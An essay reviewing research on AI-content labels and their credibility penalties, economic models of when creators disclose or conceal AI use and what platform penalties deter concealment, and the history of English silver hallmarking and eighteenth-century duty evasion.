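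Two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 respondents in total, tested what happens when only some AI images have labels. According to *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Labels also made respondents less likely to believe or share posts with AI images, even when the claims were true.

Not every experiment has found an effect on unlabelled items. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found none when they labelled news headlines as AI-generated, and suggest that text and images may work differently. Another text experiment found the opposite effect on labelled false claims. According to *AI disclosure labels may do more harm than good* (2026), a press release about research in the *Journal of Science Communication*, AI labels on science posts made false claims more credible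 and true claims less credible. The Debrief reports more than 400 participants, far fewer than in the image studies, so the rise for false claims needs replication. The drop for true claims is better supported, since it also appeared in both image studies.

### Guessing without a label

Most content people see has no label and no explanation of what a missing label means, so they judge its origin from the content itself, including how much they like it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 readers of a blog judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made. The median reader got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. Readers judged the picture they named as their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other readers judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time.

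After adjusting for differences between readers and between pictures, the researchers estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points, about the same for AI pictures as for human ones. Even among the readers most hostile to AI art, about a third or more chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed a person had made it.

Readers named their favourites after judging all the pictures, so some may have chosen from those they had already decided were human-made. But the researchers found the same pattern in a poetry experiment, where 230 people rated each poem before guessing who wrote it. For each extra point they gave a poem on a seven-point scale, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a person wrote it. If liking a work leads people to infer a human maker, a false mark is least necessary for passing off the most appealing AI pictures as human-made.

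Wrong guesses can also hurt honest publishers. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Many participants thought the real photograph was synthetic. People who believed the image was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly, even when the photograph was authentic. Labels did little to correct these mistakes. The study randomly assigned images but not beliefs, so part of the gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet and were quicker to suspect its pictures.

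How people judge an item also depends on the mix of content around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written the profiles lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI writing. Researchers call this the Replicant Effect. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) applies it to Amazon, where buyers can't verify who wrote a book and may suspect any title. Buyers might therefore distrust each book less in a shop that sold only AI books than in one that sold a few undisclosed AI books among the rest.

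Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-made faces. Some faces had a label, either "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and some of the labels were wrong. Brain responses differed between faces with and without labels, but not between real and AI-made faces. Wrong labels prompted people to re-evaluate the face, but labels had no measurable effect on emotional responses. The sample was small, but the results suggest that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label.

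### What a label costs the discloser

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) gives the best estimate for a general population. Most label experiments recruit volunteers from online panels, but this one used a random sample of British addresses, which yielded 3,861 adults. In mid-2024, they read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, it ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and a small AI icon.

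The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. Readers were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. Their support for it and their general worry about misinformation did not change measurably. These effects are a small drawback for a publisher that mainly wants to persuade people.

Before showing the article, Wang and colleagues also told half of the participants what generative AI is and that news media were starting to use it. They expected this explanation to increase the label's penalty, but it reduced the penalty by 0.160 points. That implies a penalty of roughly 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Part of the penalty may therefore come from unfamiliarity, although the sentence about ChatGPT could also have brought to mind opinions about that product.

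Disclosing AI use seems to lower opinions of people more than opinions of texts. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, measured how much people trust supervisors, subordinates, professors and others who admit to using AI at work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, they ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust consistently fell after disclosure. Trust fell under every wording they tried, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. When they pooled their results, the loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear.

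Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. In one example, a human resources manager says that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Colleagues may think that this is not how people normally do the job, that she is avoiding the effort, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. In a vignette experiment and a replication, disclosure made work seem less normal, less effortful and less reflective of the person's own judgement, and trust fell along with these perceptions. Colleagues could have all three concerns even if the shortlist were good, so better AI might not prevent the loss of trust. The first concern would weaken, though, if AI use became ordinary.

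In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions*, Rae (2024) gave participants news, travel, health and joke texts, all written by people, and attributed them to a person, a person with AI assistance, or an AI. Participants thought less of the creator when they believed the creator had used AI, but they judged the content about the same.

Disclosure can harm advertisers more directly. MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, a trade-press report, describes research in which AI disclosures lowered the share of people who clicked on an ad by 2.23 percentage points. The drop was larger for handmade products and smaller for ads that emphasised a brand's machine-driven efficiency. People apparently took AI in the ad as a sign of low effort in the product, which is more damaging for handmade goods than for factory-made ones.

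### When labels make little difference

Some labels don't measurably change how much a message persuades people. In June 2026 PsyPost reported an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The researchers told some that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the label they saw, but the messages moved opinions by almost 10 points with or without a label. This fits the British result, where readers found the labelled article less accurate but supported the policy just as much.

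A label also has little effect if it repeats what people already assume. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared banners above a chatbot in an experiment with 2,610 participants. One read "This chatbot is AI, not human", and people who saw it responded much like those who saw no banner. More explicit warnings, for example that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, lowered trust slightly. Most people who open a chatbot presumably know that they are talking to AI, so they learned nothing new from the plain banner, whereas readers would learn something from a similar label on a newspaper article.

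More detail doesn't reliably help the discloser. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how AI had contributed. Trust and subscriptions fell only with the detailed version, while readers checked sources more often with both kinds of disclosure. A one-line disclosure might still lower trust or subscriptions, since an experiment with 40 people could easily miss a drop as small as the one that Wang and colleagues needed thousands of people to measure.

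A label may improve readers' judgement more if it helps them check the claims as well as identify the author. In an experiment in *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), participants with no provenance information rated true and fabricated text about the same. A plain AI label helped less than a "provenance density" score, which readers treated as a measure of the evidence behind the text. The score could also mislead people, who may trust the number and stop reading critically.

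Wording also matters when a platform wants to slow the spread of misleading images. LeeYouk summarises research by Wittenberg and colleagues that compared labels saying how an image was made with labels warning that it might mislead. Both kinds made people less likely to believe misleading posts, but labels that gave only the AI origin had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts.

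A 2026 evidence review on the website of the Social Science Research Council found that content labels reduce credibility modestly on average, but that the effects differ widely by medium, design and context. The average is therefore a poor guide to the effect of any particular label. An artist, a newspaper and a chatbot company can all cite real evidence and still disagree about how much a label would harm them.

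The penalty may also change with time. When Wang and colleagues ran their study, 53% of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, and the short introduction alone shrank the penalty. In the University of Arizona's account of their work, Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether distrust of disclosed AI use will fade as the technology spreads. They found that staying silent is also risky, because people are trusted less when somebody else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves.

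## When does it pay to disclose AI use?

Whether creators benefit from hiding AI use depends on the penalty for hiding it and on what audiences infer from silence. In the early 1980s, economists studied this inference in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. They found conditions under which sellers never gain from silence, because buyers assume the worst of a seller who says nothing. AI content meets few of those conditions, which is one reason platforms and lawmakers have turned to penalties.

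### The unraveling argument

Suppose three illustrators sell similar prints: a hand painter, a retoucher who paints over AI images, and a prompter who sells unedited AI images. If buyers knew how each print was made, they would pay 100 for the hand painter's, 80 for the retoucher's and 60 for the prompter's. They can't tell the prints apart, but they know that each kind makes up a third of the market. If nobody discloses anything, they pay the average, 80.

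The hand painter can prove how she works and get 100, so she does. The undisclosed prints now come only from the retoucher and the prompter, and buyers who realise this pay 70 for them. The retoucher then gains 10 by proving that her work is worth 80. That leaves only the prompter, whose undisclosed prints sell for 60. Economists call this unraveling. Everyone but the worst type discloses, and buyers learn as much from the prompter's silence as they would from a label.

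Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a seller with boxes that might hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", a buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, the box is probably empty. Grossman thought this result fairly obvious where good sellers compete with bad ones, but found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist.

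Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion using a model in which a salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and may withhold any of them but can't misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and treats anything withheld as unfavourable, so the salesman does best by reporting everything.

Both arguments need all of these premises:

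- Sellers know the quality of what they sell, and buyers know that they know.
- Sellers can prove that quality at no cost.
- Sellers can stay silent or be vague, but they can't lie.
- Buyers agree on which qualities are better and draw the right conclusion from silence.

If the premises hold, a law requiring disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying, so AI labelling laws would be redundant. AI users still wouldn't label their work, just as the prompter in the example never discloses anything. The people who disclose are those with something good to prove, so unraveling would lead people to prove that their work is human-made and leave AI work unmarked. Buyers would then correctly presume that unmarked work is AI-made, even without a labelling law.

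### When proof is costly or missing

Proof usually takes time or money. The hand painter might have to film herself at work or pay somebody to inspect her studio. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a fixed cost, a manager reveals news only if it is good enough to exceed a threshold. The threshold rises with the cost, as *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) summarises. In a later paper, Verrecchia found that the threshold falls as the information becomes more precise, because withholding it is then more damaging. A more reliable provenance record should therefore make silence look worse.

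With three illustrators, unraveling goes ahead as before if proof costs 5. If proof costs 25, the retoucher never proves anything, because she would be left with 55 after paying for it, and a print sells for 60 even when buyers assume the worst about it.

At intermediate costs, the outcome depends on what buyers already believe. Suppose proof costs 15. If buyers presume that prints without proof are the prompter's and pay 60, the retoucher prefers to pay for proof and keep 65, so the presumption is correct. If buyers think that prints without proof come from retouchers and prompters alike and pay 70, the retoucher stays silent, and this belief is also correct. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves more generally that costs rule out unraveling only when they outweigh the gain from disclosure, but that below that level equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist. In such a market, a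 platform or law that changed the default presumption could change who discloses without changing anyone's costs.

The lower price of AI work is the bad news that disclosure reveals. It isn't a disclosure cost in Verrecchia's sense, because sceptical buyers would also pay that lower price for work without a disclosure.

Some sellers have no proof to show. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) describes the accounting scholar Ronald Dye's 1985 model, in which a sender can either reveal the truth or say nothing, and some senders have nothing to reveal. In Milgrom's earlier model, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He called this an extreme assumption and suggested that a salesman with an unknown amount of data would be a promising case to study.

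If 40% of illustrators of each kind can't prove how they work, the silent prints include some by hand painters and retouchers who would have disclosed if they could. The average silent print is then worth 73, so the prompter gets 13 more than his work is worth. If 90% can't prove it, silent prints are worth 79, almost as much as if nobody disclosed.

AI content today is close to the 90% case. Most phones and cameras don't sign their pictures, and platforms often discard the provenance records of signed pictures. A newspaper that buys an illustration from an agency may not know whether AI made it. Viewers therefore have good reason not to treat every unmarked picture as fake, which benefits people who hide their AI use.

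### When buyers trust too much or sellers lie

Real buyers are also less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about withheld information unless they got repeated feedback. Senders who expected receivers to be gullible withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average.

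A habit of trusting unlabelled content is harder to correct with AI content than in the laboratory, where a player can learn after each round what a silent sender was hiding. Someone scrolling through a feed almost never finds out where an unlabelled picture came from. If three quarters of buyers take unmarked prints to be hand-painted and pay 100, while the rest pay 60, the average is 90, so the retoucher does better by staying silent than by proving that her work is worth 80.

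When buyers have limited attention, sellers disclose selectively. In another version of Milgrom's game, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An illustrator with one line under a picture might write "inked by hand" and leave out that an AI model drew the composition. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of markets for AI systems, similarly notes that developers can choose what to include in the documents describing their models. The paper also cites nutrition labelling, where makers of good products disclosed voluntarily and makers of bad ones often didn't.

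Lying does more damage than any of this. In the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye, as *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) notes, people can conceal evidence but not falsify it. If anyone can write "hand-painted" without consequence, the prompter will write it too, so buyers will go back to paying 80 for everything and the hand painter will have no way to stand out.

A claim that people can fake is still informative if faking it costs more than it earns. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) states this condition in terms of the premium that buyers pay for credible human work. Honest proof must cost less than the premium, and a false claim must cost more, counting legal liability and damage to reputation. For example, if the premium is 40, a certificate of human authorship that costs a painter 15 will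 work if a fraudster expects to lose more than 40 by faking it. The paper predicts that the premium will grow as AI work fills the market, which would reward honest painters more but also raise the penalty needed to deter fraudsters.

Grossman offers another remedy for quality that buyers can't check, a warranty against some visible failure that is more common in bad products. An illustrator could promise a full refund if a print turned out to be AI-made. How well this promise deters false claims depends on how likely buyers are to discover them. If buyers discover 5% of false claims, a refund of 100 costs the prompter 5 on average, while the claim earns him 40.

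### Defaults that penalise silence

When unraveling fails to bring about disclosure, legislators can try to do so with a rule. In 1989, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term *penalty default* for a rule that applies when the parties to a contract have said nothing, and that the better-informed party would not want. That party then has a reason to speak up. A standard example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A carrier was late in delivering a broken mill shaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make him pay for the lost profits because he had no reason to know that the mill depended on the shaft. A customer with unusually much at stake therefore has to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then charge more or take more care.

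The creator of a work nearly always knows more about its provenance than the buyer does. A presumption that unmarked work is unverified or AI-made is therefore a penalty default, because a painter who works by hand loses money on each print until she shows how she works.

The mill owner could avoid the penalty by saying one sentence, but a photographer whose phone doesn't sign pictures can't avoid it that way. Where proof is missing or expensive, a penalty default draws out little information and mostly takes money from honest people. It also makes forged certificates more profitable.

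### How large a penalty has to be

Penalties for hiding AI use work on a different principle, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime. A sanction deters someone who weighs costs and benefits if the sanction multiplied by the chance of detection is greater than the gain. The prompter gains 40 by passing off a print as hand-painted, so the sanction must exceed 67 if he has a 60% chance of being caught, 200 if the chance is 20%, and 800 if it is 5%. If he must also give back the 40 when caught, these figures drop to 27, 160 and 760.

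Becker saw that governments can trade the chance of catching offenders against the size of the fine. Detection is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so it seems cheapest to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. This approach has two problems when applied to AI labels. Many uploaders are anonymous or can't pay a large fine, and a heavier penalty does more harm each time a platform wrongly accuses somebody.

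### Avoid, disclose or conceal

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) applies this reasoning to a platform such as YouTube that requires creators to label AI content. In the model, each creator makes one post and can work by hand, use AI and disclose it, or use AI and conceal it.

A hand-made post has quality 1 and earns revenue 1. An AI post has quality *v*, which can be above or below 1. Once viewers know that AI made it, they value it at only a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* is lower for creators whose audiences care more about authenticity. The platform detects AI posts with probability *β*. When it catches a creator who hid AI use, the post keeps only a further fraction *k* of its value, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. The platform takes a share *r* of revenue. A post costs *c* to make by hand and a smaller amount, *δc*, to make with AI.

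The creator's payoffs are:

- By hand: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- AI, disclosed: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*
- AI, concealed: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*

Someone who has already decided to use AI only has to compare the last two. The production cost *δc* and the factor (1 − *r*) appear in both and cancel out. Disclosure is at least as good as concealment when

*fv* ≥ *β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*

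Moving the penalty to one side gives

*p* ≥ *v*[(1 − *β*) − *f*(1 − *βk*)] / *β*

Suppose an AI post is as good as a hand-made one (*v* = 1). Viewers would halve its value if they knew its origin (*f* = 0.5), and would cut the remaining value by a fifth if the platform exposed it (*k* = 0.8). If the platform detects 60% of undisclosed AI posts (*β* = 0.6), disclosure pays only when the penalty is at least 0.23, or 23% of what a hand-made post earns before commission. If it detects 20% (*β* = 0.2), the penalty must be at least 1.9, almost the revenue of two hand-made posts. The table also covers other detection rates and an audience that discounts AI posts less.

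| Chance of detection (*β*) | Penalty needed if viewers keep half the value (*f* = 0.5) | Penalty needed if they keep 90% (*f* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| 20% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| 33% | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| 60% | 0.23 | none |

When audiences barely mind AI use, it takes almost no enforcement to get creators to disclose it. A trivial penalty is therefore enough for a maker of product videos, but the penalty for a portrait painter may have to be severe.

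The most obvious sanction for many platforms is to remove the post. In the example, an exposed post still earns 0.4, so removing it is a penalty of 0.4. That is enough to make disclosure the better choice at a detection rate of 60% but not at 33%. In general, removal is enough only if *β*, the chance of being caught, is at least 1 − *f*, the share of value lost to an honest label. Otherwise the platform needs a harsher penalty, such as suspending accounts or cutting off their advertising income.

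Wu and colleagues assume that *β* is above 0.5, which excludes the first three rows, but *β* is often lower on real platforms. Instagram, for example, labelled only 14% of the AI posts in Indicator's March audit, and at that rate the penalty would have to be about 3. A creator who strips the mark first is even less likely to be detected.

### What the platform wants

The formula leaves out the option of working by hand, and it doesn't show which penalty the platform would choose. In Wu and colleagues' model, the platform earns a share of all revenue and sets the penalty that maximises its income. The results below come from their equilibrium formulas, using the paper's illustrative values (*k* = 0.8, *β* = 0.6, a 30% commission and a hand-production cost of 0.5) and assuming that AI halves that cost.

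| Outcome | AI quality *v* = 1 | *v* = 1.5 | *v* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's best penalty | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Creators who work by hand | 64% | 32% | 0% |
| Creators who conceal AI use | 0% | 21% | 77% |
| Creators who disclose AI use | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Platform's income compared with having no disclosure rule | +5% | −2% | −7% |
| Creators' total profit compared with having no disclosure rule | −11% | −22% | −9% |

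At *v* = 1, a penalty of 0.11 is enough to stop concealment, although the formula gave 0.23 for a creator with *f* = 0.5. That creator earns more by painting by hand than by disclosing AI use, so the penalty only has to make concealment less profitable than painting. Enforcement therefore leads some people to disclose and others to paint by hand.

Wu and colleagues describe the platform's policy as moving from strict deterrence to partial screening and then to deregulation as AI improves. In these figures the penalty rises, stays at 0.31 for a while as concealment spreads, and then drops straight to zero. By that stage nobody works by hand, and a penalty would only reduce the income from good AI posts.

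The platform's interests also differ from everyone else's. In this model, creators as a group always lose from a disclosure rule, even when the platform gains. The rule always reduces the share of AI posts that appear without a label, but it improves the average quality of posts only if AI content is worse than human content. Once AI content is better, the rule drives out some of the best posts. Under the rule, better detection never raises the platform's income and lowers it once concealment is attractive enough, so a platform that could choose would have little reason to invest in detection.

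With the figures in the table, the platform would drop the rule once AI posts were about a third better than hand-made ones. A platform that keeps the rule after that point does so because a law or public pressure requires it, and it will prefer to enforce the rule weakly. However, Wu and colleagues count only revenue and production costs. Their model leaves out the harm that a fake disaster picture does to the people who believe it, so the best policy for the platform isn't necessarily a good one.

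### Rival models

Gao, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Pandora Box or Golden Fleece*, also model a platform that regulates creators' use of AI, and find that it regulates fairly weakly while AI is weak. This may conflict less than it seems to with strict deterrence followed by deregulation, because the penalty in Wu and colleagues' model is also low when AI is poor. Hardly anyone is then tempted to conceal AI use, so a small penalty deters them all. The models still differ on what happens later. Gao and colleagues find that creators and the platform may become less willing to adopt AI as it draws on more knowledge, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model good enough AI drives out human work.

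Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When capability hurts*, model two creators who compete on price. Some consumers can recognise AI work, and creators who hide their use of AI face a penalty. When AI is fairly weak, a moderate rise in the share of discerning consumers makes the less creative competitor more likely to disclose. If such consumers make up much of the market, that creator stops using AI. Very capable AI can intensify price competition so much that the less creative competitor refuses to use it. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that mandatory disclosure may backfire where people strongly dislike AI, by discouraging its use. Wu and colleagues' low-*f* creators similarly return to working by hand, although whether that counts as backfiring depends on the rule's purpose.

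### Three assumptions that matter

Wu and colleagues assume that the detector is equally accurate for AI and human work, so at *β* = 0.6 it flags 40% of human-made posts as AI. They remove this problem by assuming that human creators can always overturn a false flag on appeal, at no cost. That second assumption is the weakest part of the model, because an appeal takes time, a post can earn most of its money in its first days, and many creators have no proof to offer.

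At the other extreme, where no appeal succeeds, a painter with *f* = 0.5 earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.4 − *p* with probability 0.4. She earns 0.5 for certain if she falsely labels her painting as AI-made, so she is better off with the false label once the penalty *p* exceeds 0.65. Real appeals would fall somewhere between these extremes, but any failure rate makes heavy penalties less attractive than they are in the model, especially when the detector is poor, which is when the formula calls for the heaviest penalties. Detectors that only read marks would accuse fewer painters, but they miss every AI post whose mark is gone.

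The model also treats the chance of detection as fixed, whereas creators can often change it. *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies an online art platform that first required AI labels and later added software that read files' metadata and labelled AI works automatically. Evasion fell after the first change and rebounded after the second, although by Becker's rule better detection should have deterred more people. The paper's explanation is that the software made detection predictable, so creators learned how to avoid it. The chance of being caught rose for creators who left the metadata in place but probably fell for those who deleted it. The study compares behaviour just before and just after each change, so other events at the same time could have contributed. It is still the most direct evidence so far on how creators respond to enforcement.

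Audiences on that platform changed too. After automatic labelling began, unlabelled works attracted more engagement and sales, which raised the reward for evading the label. Wu and colleagues' viewers are already as trusting as they can be, since they value any unlabelled post at its full quality *v*. Sceptical viewers would value it at some fraction *s* of that, and the penalty needed becomes

*p* ≥ *v*[(1 − *β*)*s* − *f*(1 − *βk*)] / *β*

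With a detection rate of 20% and the original audience, if modest suspicion leads viewers to value unlabelled posts a fifth less (*s* = 0.8), the penalty needed falls from 1.9 to 1.1. If they valued them nearly half less, no penalty would be needed. But the discount applies to every unlabelled post, so a painter who can't prove that she works by hand also loses a fifth of her posts' value.

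## How did hallmarking treat unmarked silver, and what stopped evasion?

Since the Middle Ages, English silversmiths have faced a stricter version of the suspicion that costs honest painters money. They could bear it because, unlike many painters, they could prove what they were selling, since an assay of a few scrapings shows how pure the metal is. For nearly forty years in the eighteenth century, Parliament taxed silver that was assayed, and many silversmiths skipped the assay and faked the hallmark.

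### Marks that identified people

Sterling silver is 92.5% pure, and a buyer can't tell by eye whether a spoon is sterling or contains much more copper. *History of Hallmarking*, by the Assay Office of the Goldsmiths' Company, a London guild, dates the first English attempt to deal with this to 1238, when Henry III told the City of London to choose six goldsmiths to supervise the others. In 1300 Edward I ordered wardens of the craft to go from shop to shop, test the work, and strike a leopard's head on whatever passed. No silver vessel was allowed to leave its maker's hands without that mark.

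An ordinance of 1363 added the maker's mark, which identified the goldsmith responsible. In 1478 Parliament made the Company liable for penalties if the official in charge of marking misbehaved. The Company responded by employing an assayer at Goldsmiths' Hall, which is probably where the word *hallmark* comes from, and by adding a letter that changed every year to identify the warden on duty. From then on, anyone who found substandard metal with valid marks could trace both its maker and the person who had approved it.

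The Company even marked changes of staff within a year. Cripps, in *Old English Plate* (1899), attributes a small ring under the letter for 1567 to the arrival that December of a new assayer, Thomas Keelynge. Two goldsmiths complained that Keelynge had broken up their plate unjustly. They said that when they reworked some of the same metal and sent it in under another maker's mark, it passed.

In 1597 the Attorney-General prosecuted John Moore and Robert Thomas, two new members of the Company, for selling plate worth at least twelve pence an ounce less than the standard. They had put counterfeits of all three official marks on it. The court sent them to the pillory at Westminster with their ears nailed to it. They then stood in the pillory at Cheapside, lost an ear each, were fined £6 13s. 4d., and went to prison.

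Cripps also records that in 1643 Charles I demanded loans to pay for the Civil War and accepted silver instead of money. The king's warrants valued marked plate at 5s. an ounce and unmarked plate at 4s. 4d., 13% less. These were official wartime valuations rather than market prices, but figures for the discount on unverified silver are rare.

Compulsory marking also failed at times without any dishonesty. In 1697 Parliament raised the standard for plate to stop people melting down coins, and prescribed new marks, but it authorised no assay office outside London to strike them. Until 1701 provincial silversmiths had no lawful way to get their work marked, and they put irregular marks on the little silver they made.

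### What a trader may call an unmarked spoon

For most of this history, silversmiths could not lawfully sell new plate without marks. Parliament's *Plate Duty Act 1719* barred the sale of any new silver vessel until an assay office had tested and marked it, but exempted silver wire and things too small to take a mark.

The modern rule, in section 1 of Parliament's *Hallmarking Act 1973*, allows a shop to sell an unmarked spoon but makes it an offence to describe the spoon as silver, whether on a ticket or in a catalogue. The same applies to gold and platinum. The rule covers only people acting in the course of a business. Traders can still write "gold plated" if "plated" is at least as large as the rest of the lettering, and they can use "gold" or "silver" for a colour.

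An article counts as unhallmarked if it lacks the approved marks or if someone has improperly altered it since it was marked. For example, a mug with genuine marks loses their protection if someone adds a spout to make it a jug, much as an edit breaks the signature on a C2PA record. Having the added part tested and marked fixes this.

Several kinds of article are exempt. They include coins, raw metal, goods for export, articles for medical or scientific use, and pieces that are too small: under 1 gram for gold, 5 grams for silver and half a gram for platinum, provided the metal is pure enough. Old pieces are exempt too. The same assay office's guide for dealers, *Antique Silver and the Law*, explains that a trader may now describe an unmarked piece as silver if somebody made it before 1950 and it is at least 80% pure. (The 1973 Act originally set the cut-off at 1900.)

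The exemption for old pieces comes with a default legal presumption that a piece dates from after the cut-off "until the contrary is proved". Suppose a dealer buys an unmarked teapot that looks like work of the 1930s. If she calls it silver and Trading Standards (the local officials who enforce consumer law) prosecute her, she must prove that it is old enough to be exempt. She also has a defence if she believed what somebody else told her about the piece and couldn't with reasonable diligence have discovered that it wasn't exempt.

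An owner who can't prove her teapot's age can send it to an assay office, pay a fee, and get it back with this year's marks if the silver is good. The presumption against unmarked silver is a penalty default, and the most important part of its design is that an honest owner can escape it cheaply by paying for a test. The law only prevents the teapot from being called silver until someone has tested it, so nobody has to presume that it is base metal.

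Under the Act's original text, removing or defacing a hallmark without an assay office's written consent carried up to two years in prison, though anyone may still destroy a marked piece for scrap without that consent. Forging a mark, or moving one from one article to another, carried up to ten years. The heavier penalty makes sense because sellers want the mark.

### The silver duty of 1720

From 1 June 1720, the Act of 1719 restored the sterling standard and charged a duty of sixpence on every troy ounce of new silver plate. The Mint was paying 5s. 4d. an ounce for marked plate in 1697, so the duty was a little under a tenth of the metal's value. It came to 12s. 6d. on a 25-ounce coffee pot. Cripps found that a first-class table service for an ambassador or viceroy weighed about 7,000 ounces in those years, so the duty on one would have been £175.

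The statute taxed plate that "shall or ought to be touched, assayed or marked", so a maker owed duty even on a pot that never went to the assay office. To collect the duty, the Excise had each silversmith send the nearest Excise Office a list of his newly hallmarked wares. Officers then came to weigh them, and he had up to six weeks to pay. The officers depended on the list, and a maker who had skipped the Hall had no reason to put the piece on it. In practice, the duty was therefore a tax on hallmarked silver, which is how accounts often describe it, including McKinley's article for collectors, *The Background to "Duty Dodgers"*.

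Some makers left the marks off. Paul de Lamerie, the most famous silversmith of the period, left some of his work unmarked, and a fair amount of unmarked English plate survives from these years. His customers presumably trusted his name. Other makers struck their own mark several times so that it looked like a full set at a glance.

Others copied the official marks with what the trade calls soft punches, mostly between about 1730 and 1750. The maker softened a metal with a lower melting point than silver, pressed it into a genuine set of marks, let it cool, and then used it to stamp a new piece. The copied marks tend to be shallow and blurred. Many of the known examples are by Edward Feline, whose own mark is much sharper than the ones next to it because he was entitled to own that punch. On one piece marked for 1733, his mark is distorted, and the Assay Office's guide suggests he may have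 done this to hide his identity.

According to McKinley, the most common way to fake a hallmark was transposition, which meant moving marks from one piece to another. The duty on a 25-ounce coffee pot was 12s. 6d. If a silversmith took a 3-ounce salver to the Hall, paid 1s. 6d. and then soldered its marks into the pot, he saved 11s. If he used the marks from an old salver, he saved the full 12s. 6d. Collectors call these pieces duty dodgers, and many are eighteenth-century in shape but carry seventeenth-century marks.

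The valuations of 1643 suggest why so many makers faked hallmarks instead of leaving them off. If the same gap still held, unmarked silver sold for 52 pence an ounce and marked silver for 60, or 54 after duty. An honest mark therefore gained the maker twopence an ounce, while a false one avoided the duty and gained eight, less the trouble of making it. A high fee for a certificate of human authorship would likewise tempt even people who qualify for one to forge it.

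### The Act of 1739 and its punches

The practice spread so widely that the Goldsmiths' Company drafted its own bill, written by a committee that included de Lamerie. Some books date Parliament's *Act for the better preventing frauds and abuses in gold and silver wares* to 1738 and others to 1739. The calendar is enough to explain the difference, though McKinley attributes it to a delay in Parliament. The legal year then began on 25 March, so the session's opening day, 1 February 1739 by modern reckoning, was recorded as 1 February 1738. The bill received royal assent on 14 June 1739.

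The Act reset the purity standards and, according to Cripps, paid particular attention to excess solder, which let makers pad out good silver with worse metal. It also ordered every goldsmith to destroy his existing punches and register new ones at the Hall, in a new style of lettering. The Company hoped this would help it detect counterfeits.

The Company also changed its own punches. It had planned to do this when the new date letter came in, but the bill was late, so the letter for 1739 went into use on 6 June in the old plain shield. New punches with indented outlines followed on 18 July and stayed in use until May 1756. McKinley describes a coffee pot with a date letter in the pre-1739 outline and a lion and leopard in the later one. No assay office would have struck that combination, so someone must have put the set together after July 1739. The new Act was already in force by then,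 so it didn't end transposition.

### Did the penalty or the repeal end it?

In the session of 1757–58, Parliament then made counterfeiting a hallmark a felony punishable by death. Some accounts date the statute, 31 Geo. II c. 32, to 1757 and others to 1758 because the session spanned both years. The same Act replaced the sixpenny duty with an annual licence for dealers in gold and silver. Evasion of the duty stopped at this point, which could be due to either the death penalty or the change in taxation.

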